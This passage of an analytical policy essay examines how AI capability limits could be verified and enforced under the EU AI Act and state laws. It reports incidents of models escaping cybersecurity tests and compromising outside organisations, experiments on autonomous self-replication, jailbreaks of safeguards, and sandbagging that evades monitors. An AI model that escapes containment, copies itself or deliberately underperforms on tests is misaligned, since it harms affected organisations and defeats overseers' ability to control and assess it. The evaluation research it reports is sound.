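The Act instead deals with these dangers by placing duties on developers. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control.

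The Act mainly uses training computation as a proxy for how advanced a model is, and presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due while the model is still in training.

These duties don't ban any capability. Suppose a company finds that its model could help an untrained person make a pathogen. It can comply by restricting who uses the model, adding safeguards and documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It doesn't have to delete the model or train the knowledge out of it. The regulator then has to judge whether the company took enough care, and that judgment is easier to dispute in court than whether an app undresses people in photos.

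The Commission has had formal powers over these developers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fortune (2026) reports that the Office can also interview staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for people who work in the industry. Agence Europe reports that governments drafted rules for physical inspections during the Omnibus negotiations, with powers like those in competition law.

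The prospect of these powers didn't make the largest companies forthcoming. In March, an official told Bertuzzi that some smaller developers had cooperated while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the summary of training data that the law already required (*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). Becker's theory predicts this behaviour when nobody can yet impose a penalty.

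The AI Office's capacity is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Three days later, the Commission said it was adding 38 staff to the Office. The EU's cybersecurity agency has also begun testing two of the most advanced models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (The Next Web) points out that it isn't clear what would follow if the agency found a serious problem.

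Becker's reasoning would put the highest fines on the breaches that are hardest to catch, but the AI Act does roughly the opposite. The maximum fine for breaking an Article 5 ban is 7% of turnover. Outsiders are less likely to see a developer neglect its duties on a general-purpose model, yet the maximum fine for that is 3%, or €15 million if that is higher. Suppose a breach earns a large company 1% of its turnover, and the company expects the maximum fine if caught. The 7% rate deters it when its chance of having to pay is above about 14%, but at the 3% rate the chance has to be above 33%. Legislators may well have thought that violating people's rights deserves a heavier punishment than careless risk assessment.

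A company could lose far more if the Commission took one of its models off the European market. This threat is much weaker for a model that the company never meant to release.

### Agents that left their test environments

An incident at OpenAI tested the reach of the Commission's new powers in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, the company disclosed that several of its models had escaped into Hugging Face's systems and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure during internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that existed only inside the company.

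Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing records of its evaluations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

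As with the police searches, old records exposed some of the breaches, but outsiders had no right to request the AI companies' records, and the companies chose when to review them. Anthropic encouraged other labs to review theirs, but a lab that did not want to know could have declined.

Companies don't always report what they do know. Soares also describes an incident in May, when OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't submit the report the AI Act required. The duty to report already existed then, but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

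Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before the new powers began. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, it asked whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

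Each company received two requests and had answered both by 24 November, according to a Taiwanese report (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*). In the second request, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't make the number of incidents public, so while the Commission may now know how often models escape, other companies, governments and voters still don't.

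Citing Bloomberg's sources, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, and it has not found either company in breach.

### The argument over research

The Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts haven't reached a consensus. Gori described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market, so it is hard to apply to a model that isn't on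 the market yet.

The Commission argues that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. This makes practical sense for models headed to customers, since a developer that must evaluate a model before release has to do so while it is unreleased. The argument is weaker for models that a developer never plans to release, and OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face incident mainly to an internal research model.

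One Commission official has taken a position between these two, saying that the Commission doesn't enforce the Act during testing but can step in once a model has escaped and affected the EU market, which Hugging Face serves. On this view, a model's ability to escape would not by itself bring it under the law. If two labs ran equally dangerous models in equally poor test environments, and only one model escaped and affected the EU market, only that model's lab would have to answer to the regulator.

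Bloomberg's sources described a broader theory in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then fault a lab for the poor test environment itself. But it would probably still learn about the environment from an escape, an employee or the lab's own answers.

One could also argue that these weren't purely laboratory tests, because the models reached real companies. The Commission's guidelines on the bans say that the research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the developers meant the tests to stay isolated, and the accident may be evidence of negligence without making the tests field trials.

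The Act treats internal use of a finished model differently from internal use of an AI system. It counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service. The guidelines also include in-house development, which the Future of Privacy Forum notes is hard to reconcile with the research exemption. The bans apply to AI systems, but the duties on systemic risk apply to the models inside them, and the Act's preamble excludes a developer's own model when the developer uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights.

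Suppose a lab uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its next chatbot. The lab could call this an internal process, but the Commission could reply that the work is essential to the product. Until a court decides, a company with good lawyers can treat internal deployment as a legal grey area, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, its remedies would still suit released products better. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had fixed the problem, or had shut one model down and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead require specific precautions, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company solves the safety problem. An inspector could check compliance without measuring the model's capabilities.

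### California and New York

Two American states regulate internal use more explicitly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) became law in December 2025, and its main duties are due to start on 1 January 2027. Both focus on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's figure.

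Under SB 53, such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally and from a model that gets around human oversight. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company must also send summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

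These summaries record some of what happens inside a lab, but the public can't read them. SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law, along with incident reports and reports from employees. Outsiders caught police in Austin and New Orleans through public-records requests. California exempted the summaries because they may contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

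| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Disputed | Companies publish how they manage the risks and send regular summaries to the state | Largely follows California |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents; the EU's code of practice sets five days for serious cybersecurity breaches | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
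| Whistleblowers | Confidential channel to the AI Office | Protection for staff who work on the most serious risks, and an anonymous channel inside large companies | No section of its own; general labour law applies |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Forbids a capability? | No | No | No |

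California's duty to report incidents is narrow. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Nobody has reported any injuries from the summer's escapes, which happened during tests of hacking ability, so a company could argue that it had no duty to report them. A regulator might disagree, but only if it learned of the escapes some other way.

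California's attorney general enforces SB 53 but, unlike the EU's AI Office, has no power under it to demand access to a model. That makes reports from employees important. SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer outside that group who noticed a hidden training project would have to rely on more general employment law. Large companies must also let the protected staff raise concerns anonymously and tell them every month how the company is handling those concerns.

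The fines are small for companies of this size. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. Bad publicity, or customers' reluctance to buy from a company that broke its own safety rules, might matter more.

A company also writes the framework that California holds it to, and can relax a limit by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can punish the company for violating its current framework or making misleading statements about catastrophic risks, but not for writing a weak framework.

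Legislators in both states had tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using it for anything except training and evaluation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also barred developers from deploying a model that would create such a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the text closer to the law California had since enacted.

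Industry opposition may explain these retreats just as well as any difficulty of verification does. But violations of the rules that survived are much easier to prove in court. California can punish a company under SB 53 without establishing what a model can do. It only has to show that the company failed to publish or report something the law requires, or didn't follow what it had put in writing.

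## Can a test show that a model has a forbidden capability?

To punish a lab under a capability limit, a regulator would have to prove that the lab's model had the forbidden ability. That is hard because an ability may leave no trace, and nobody can yet detect it by inspecting the model's weights.

Abilities also come in degrees. A model might complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of fifty, or only when an expert corrects its mistakes, so whoever drafts the rule has to decide how much ability to forbid. And a model can gain a dangerous ability that its developers never set out to create. The general training that lets a model find and fix faults in software also lets it find faults to exploit, so an inspector who searched a lab's files for a hacking project might find nothing.

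### How hard did the testers try?

Test results depend on elicitation, or how well testers bring out a model's abilities. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes spending two weeks improving one model's *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. The model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, although the model itself hadn't changed. With the institute's best scaffolding, a model could also reach a 25% success rate while processing only about 13% as much text as it needed with unoptimised scaffolding.

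The institute says it may generally underestimate what models can do. It often can't retrain them, doesn't give them as much computing time as they could use, and doesn't always build scaffolding for the particular task. A government that stole a model's weights could do all three.

A regulator learns much more when testers find a forbidden capability than when they don't, because testers who fail may have given up too early. A company that would lose a product if it found such a capability in its own model has a reason not to look hard, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it could have tried harder.

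Trying hard to draw out a capability has its own risks, because testers have to remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them. Anthropic had done this in the tests described in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

### Copying itself, step by step

Autonomous replication is probably the easiest of the feared capabilities to test, because it breaks down into steps. An AI system has to get hold of its own weights and obtain a computer to run them on, usually with money or a stolen login. Then it has to install a working copy there and keep it running when somebody tries to shut it down.

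RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests simplified versions of these steps in 20 evaluations. In some tasks, a model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require, or buy computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computers, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running.

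Scores on separate steps don't measure how often a model would complete the whole sequence. Suppose a model manages each of four steps 60% of the time. If the steps are independent and it gets one try at each, it completes all four 13% of the time (0.6⁴). If it can retry, it does much better. A model that always fails at one step never completes the sequence.

Test results also depend on how the test is scored. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 families of tasks. But that measure counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts works, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would score about 50%. The UK AI Security Institute warns that even a model with a perfect score might be unable to replicate in the real world, and might never try to.

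### The Fudan claim

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two fairly weak models had already crossed the red line of self-replication, although OpenAI and Google had rated this risk as low for their own stronger models. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested a model from Meta and one from Alibaba, both of which anyone can download. They gave each system a command line and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if the model, without human help, produced a separate, working copy that was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine.

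Pan and colleagues mostly followed the companies' methods, but their scaffolding also prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and list what it still lacked. Neither model refused. In one failed trial, the system identified a possible conflict between two programs over the same connection and shut down the one running its own model.

One fair success is enough to show that a system can copy itself, so for that question it matters little that the sample was small, at ten trials per model, as critics complained. A better objection is that the task was easy. In the ten trials, the system copied a working installation to another place on the same computer, which had enough hardware for both copies. It didn't have to pay for anything or get past anyone who wanted to stop it. In an earlier run, a system had copied itself between two computers on a local network. METR, a non-profit that tests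 AI models, sets a stricter standard for autonomous replication, under which a system must also be able to earn money and use it to obtain more computing power. Some critics added that an ordinary computer virus could also carry a model's files from machine to machine, and nobody would say the virus had a new kind of ability.

Whether the Fudan systems crossed the red line depends on its wording. The Beijing statement forbids any AI system that is "able to" copy itself without human approval. Read literally, that covers both systems and probably nearly any model that uses a command line competently, including the coding agents companies sell today. A narrower rule could exclude all of these by forbidding only systems that can spread across well-defended computers and support themselves there. Testers would then have to reproduce those conditions, and nobody has done so in public.

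A follow-up from the same university, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. According to the paper, earlier evaluations had tested subtasks, while the Fudan researchers ran the whole task.

### From 6% to 81% in nine months

Air and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, set a harder version of the whole task. The AI system had to break into a second computer, steal login details, transfer a model's files and start a working copy. The developers of Claude and GPT models keep the weights private, so these models copied one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead of themselves. The last two columns give the success rate, first excluding refusals and then counting them as failures.

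| Model | Released | Attempts | Refusals | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 42 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |

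Air and colleagues exclude refusals from the rates they report. That is the right choice for a capability limit, since a thief who copied GPT-5.4 could train the refusals away. Under a behaviour limit, a refusal counts as compliance and should be included. GPT-5.4's rate over the same 82 attempts then falls to 15%.

The zeros are harder to interpret than the 81%. If GPT-5.1 could do the task 3% of the time, about one in 13 tests of 85 attempts would still show no successes. A 3% success rate might be enough for software that can keep trying. Four months after GPT-5.1 came out, OpenAI released a model that succeeded in a third of the attempts it didn't refuse.

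Smaller models that anyone can download did surprisingly well. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single high-end chip, copied its own weights in 33% of attempts. In a separate demonstration, given one prompt, it spread from Canada to computers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

However, the researchers had built each target computer with one simple weakness and no defences. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects the results to look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring. The tests show that the models' ability rose steeply under constant conditions, but not how they would do against a competent security team. By the time these results came out, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped treating autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter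 safeguards.

In October 2026, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. They set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and planted a program on one of them with instructions to spread. Of the downloadable models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a fairly large one from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four out of five trials.

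Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that smaller models could handle single steps but couldn't string them together. But when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success at one set-up task rose from 45% to as much as 84%. A tester who hadn't thought of having the models leave notes would have reported the lower figure. If small models keep improving at the same rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year.

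Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the software project Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The simulated devices required no password, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman disclosed both points and called their result an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Kurtzer is right that they didn't demonstrate self-replication in the wild. But a test with generous conditions can still show which models fail even under those conditions, and the number that do is falling.

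The size of a model affects who could notice it spreading. The largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and have to run in data centres. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change that. An outsider would find it easier to notice such a model being copied than to find out whether it can copy itself. Anybody can test small downloadable models, but nobody knows where all the copies are. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, although it produced only about one word every three seconds.

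### Does a model help people make weapons?

Uplift is harder to test than replication because it depends on a person as well as a model. The cheapest test is a set of questions. The UK AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each on biology and chemistry, then gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience. The biologists scored 38% and the chemists 48%. Models overtook the biologists in 2024, and the best now score up to 60% higher than the experts.

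Comparing models with experts makes the scores easier to interpret, but a model that outscores biologists may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a lab. To measure uplift directly, researchers give one group of novices an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do. Ideally, they assign people at random so that the groups differ only in their tools.

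In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems at computers, spending up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted, although the experts had at most half an hour per question.

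The models working alone often outperformed the novices who were using them. The novices evidently weren't eliciting the models' best performance, so the trial also measured their skill at elicitation. A more practised group might have shown larger uplift with the same models.

The largest trial in a physical laboratory found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to work with or without AI models for eight weeks on tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with only the internet.

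AI may still have helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of tasks they didn't finish. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching somebody do it.

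The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps with manual work as well as with knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success in the cell-growing task. The institute hasn't published enough detail to show whether its tasks, models or participants explain the different results.

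### How many people a clear answer takes

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task using only the internet, and a model would raise that to 20%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (this is the trial's *power*) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

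where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two completion rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.1 and *p*₂ = 0.2, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196.

The trial therefore needs about 392 people, more than twice as many as Hong and colleagues had. Each of their participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. On the same schedule, 392 people would need a total of about 61,000 hours in a laboratory to answer one question about one set of tasks.

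Trials must be far larger when success is rarer. If a model doubles the completion rate from 1% to 2%, researchers need about 2,300 people in each group to detect the change. A rule about weapons covers very difficult tasks that hardly any novice would complete, so the doubling that matters most for safety would also be the hardest to detect.

Hong and colleagues ran into this problem. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters was also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A regulator would be wrong to read "no significant difference" as "no uplift".

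The trial also tested models that were soon out of date. It ended in August 2025, and by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A regulator who waited for a larger trial would learn even later what the tested models could do.

Even with more money, no responsible researcher would ask novices to make an actual weapon. A trial has to use safer tasks, and somebody has to judge how closely they resemble the dangerous one. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately, so a participant could succeed without being able to carry out a whole project alone.

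### Safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "Level 3" protections, which it had never used before. It chose this level largely because of the risk that the model could help people produce nuclear and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Anthropic said that, unlike with earlier models, it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was over its threshold for dangerous uplift, though it hadn't established that it was. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to the decision.

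Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it added the safeguards.

These decisions come close to what the Beijing statement called for, because the companies treated the lack of proof of safety as a reason to act. But they gave up fairly little by acting. Both companies still released their models, with more monitoring and stronger filters, and the ability remained in the models. If a law made a company delete any model whose dangerous abilities it couldn't rule out, the company would lose its product after the same finding, so its testers would be under pressure to conclude that they could rule those abilities out.

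The added safeguards slow people down, but not reliably. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. For requests related to biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to get around one system's safeguards and more than seven hours for another system released within six months of the first. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models.

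### Models that recognise a test

All these tests depend on the model performing as well as it can. A model might *sandbag*, or do badly on purpose so that testers underestimate it. Sandbagging would be easier for a model that can recognise a test, and some models can sometimes tell tests from ordinary use.

Researchers have shown that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. A model can do worse on dangerous tasks while doing as well as ever on harmless ones, and can do so subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. Sandbagging is easier to hide on harder tasks because models often fail those anyway.

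The UK AI Security Institute has tried two ways of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One uses software to read the model's answers and written reasoning. The other looks for patterns in the model's internal activity that tend to accompany sandbagging. The internal method worked well on small models, even on difficult tasks, but both methods became less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task. Software that reads only the model's output also tends to mistake honest errors for sandbagging. A regulator who relied on it would face the same problem as the cartel members in Green and Porter's model, who can't tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has fallen.

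The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no sign of models doing this unprompted. In a few cases, however, a model noticed the test and behaved differently. The search covered only what the models had written down, and the institute's results cover only models released by October 2025. So the evidence that models were honest with their testers is moderately good for that period, but it will get weaker if later models can plan more without writing out their reasoning.

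### Rules that don't need an exact measurement

If a rule leaves a wide enough margin for error, a regulator may need only a rough measurement of what a model can do to tell whether the model is on the safe side of the limit.

Hong and colleagues' trial could support a rule of this kind. They pooled the results from all their tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, and that the true figure was probably below 2.6. If a rule forbade models that made novices five times as likely to succeed, this would be decent evidence that the mid-2025 models complied, but it couldn't show whether they met a limit of 1.5 times. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, though, and Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect on computer-based tasks with models from the same period.

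Several weak tests can also add up to a strong case. RepliBench uses simplified steps, the Fudan researchers used an easy version of the whole task, and Palisade used undefended targets. No one of these shortcuts can explain why all three groups found models completing tasks that people had recently thought beyond them. A government could reasonably act on the combined evidence, even if no single result would satisfy a court.

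Arms control offers a way to give such evidence legal weight. Under SALT II, the test of one missile determined how every missile of its type was counted. Similarly, once one model had shown a dangerous ability, a regulator could presume that other models of about the same general strength had it too, and let their developers try to prove otherwise. The regulator would need a measure of general strength, such as how well a model predicts text, and would have to accept that two models with the same score can differ a good deal in their ability at biology.

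A simpler option is to forbid labs from keeping any model that scores above a set level, such as 50%, on a named test. A court could easily decide whether a lab had broken that rule. But a lab could stay within the law by testing its model with poor scaffolding, or by training it to do badly on that test while leaving its other abilities mostly unchanged.

A limit with a wide margin would also ban many models that would have done no harm. If the limit were a PhD biologist's score on the institute's questions, it would have banned leading models since 2024, including some that made no clear difference to the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory. Drug companies and medical researchers want models that are good at biology, so developers would lose a lot of business by complying. A lab that suspected the limit was far too cautious would have a commercial reason to break it and an excuse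 for doing so.

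## Which promises have AI companies kept under competition?

Some AI companies promised to limit their own models years before any law did. Outsiders had little chance of catching a breach, because the companies ran the tests themselves. Anthropic openly withdrew the best-known of these promises and published its reasons.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping people produce biological weapons, the company would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The policy called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because models that would need them were still several generations away.

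Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's safety procedures. This capability limit was conditional, since Anthropic could keep a dangerous model once it had the right safeguards.

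Anthropic's promise to pause was fairly cheap to keep at first. The company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and says the costs were reasonable. The higher levels would probably have cost far more. On 24 February 2026, before reaching those levels, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy without the commitment to pause.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) first blamed the tests. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other labs and governments to act, but the ambiguous results persuaded hardly anyone.

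Anthropic also blamed the federal government's turn towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the safeguards were more than any single company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, says that meeting its security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

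Anthropic cited competition when it narrowed its safety pledge. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's main argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

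That argument is reasonable but incomplete. A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that don't pause. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026 it had learned that they and the government wouldn't follow its example, and it was getting closer to the levels at which the promise would restrict it.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. In its defence, Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it changed the rule before the rule required a pause. But a rule that its author can repeal just before it becomes burdensome isn't a red line, even if the author follows it until then.

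Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

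Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. Outside experts will review the risk reports in certain circumstances. These promises are much easier to check than the old one because anyone can see whether a report has appeared. But keeping them doesn't require the company to stop anything.

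Outsiders can tell, without access to a lab, when a company hasn't published a document it promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but hadn't done so for its latest models, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI may also have breached California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

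### Permission to follow a rival

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, the company reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks in the world had really changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

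Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser version. The company argues that some precautions do much less good unless the whole field takes them, and says its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. Anthropic had a clause of this kind even before version 3.0. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

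OpenAI could reduce a careless rival's commercial advantage by relaxing its own safeguards, much as a cartel member can match a secret price cut. But unlike a price war, which lowers prices for customers, a race to relax safeguards leaves the public with more dangerous models.

If three labs each promise to stay slightly safer than their least careful competitor, all three can lower their safety to just above that of a careless fourth lab without breaking their promises. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

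The clause in OpenAI's framework applies when a rival releases a system, which everyone can see. A rival that used a dangerous model only for its own research could gain just as much without triggering the clause. OpenAI would have no public reason to relax its safeguards, and might not know that it had fallen behind.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, although no law or treaty required it to. The first pause came after its models escaped into Hugging Face's systems. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them in tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training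 runs were still on hold.

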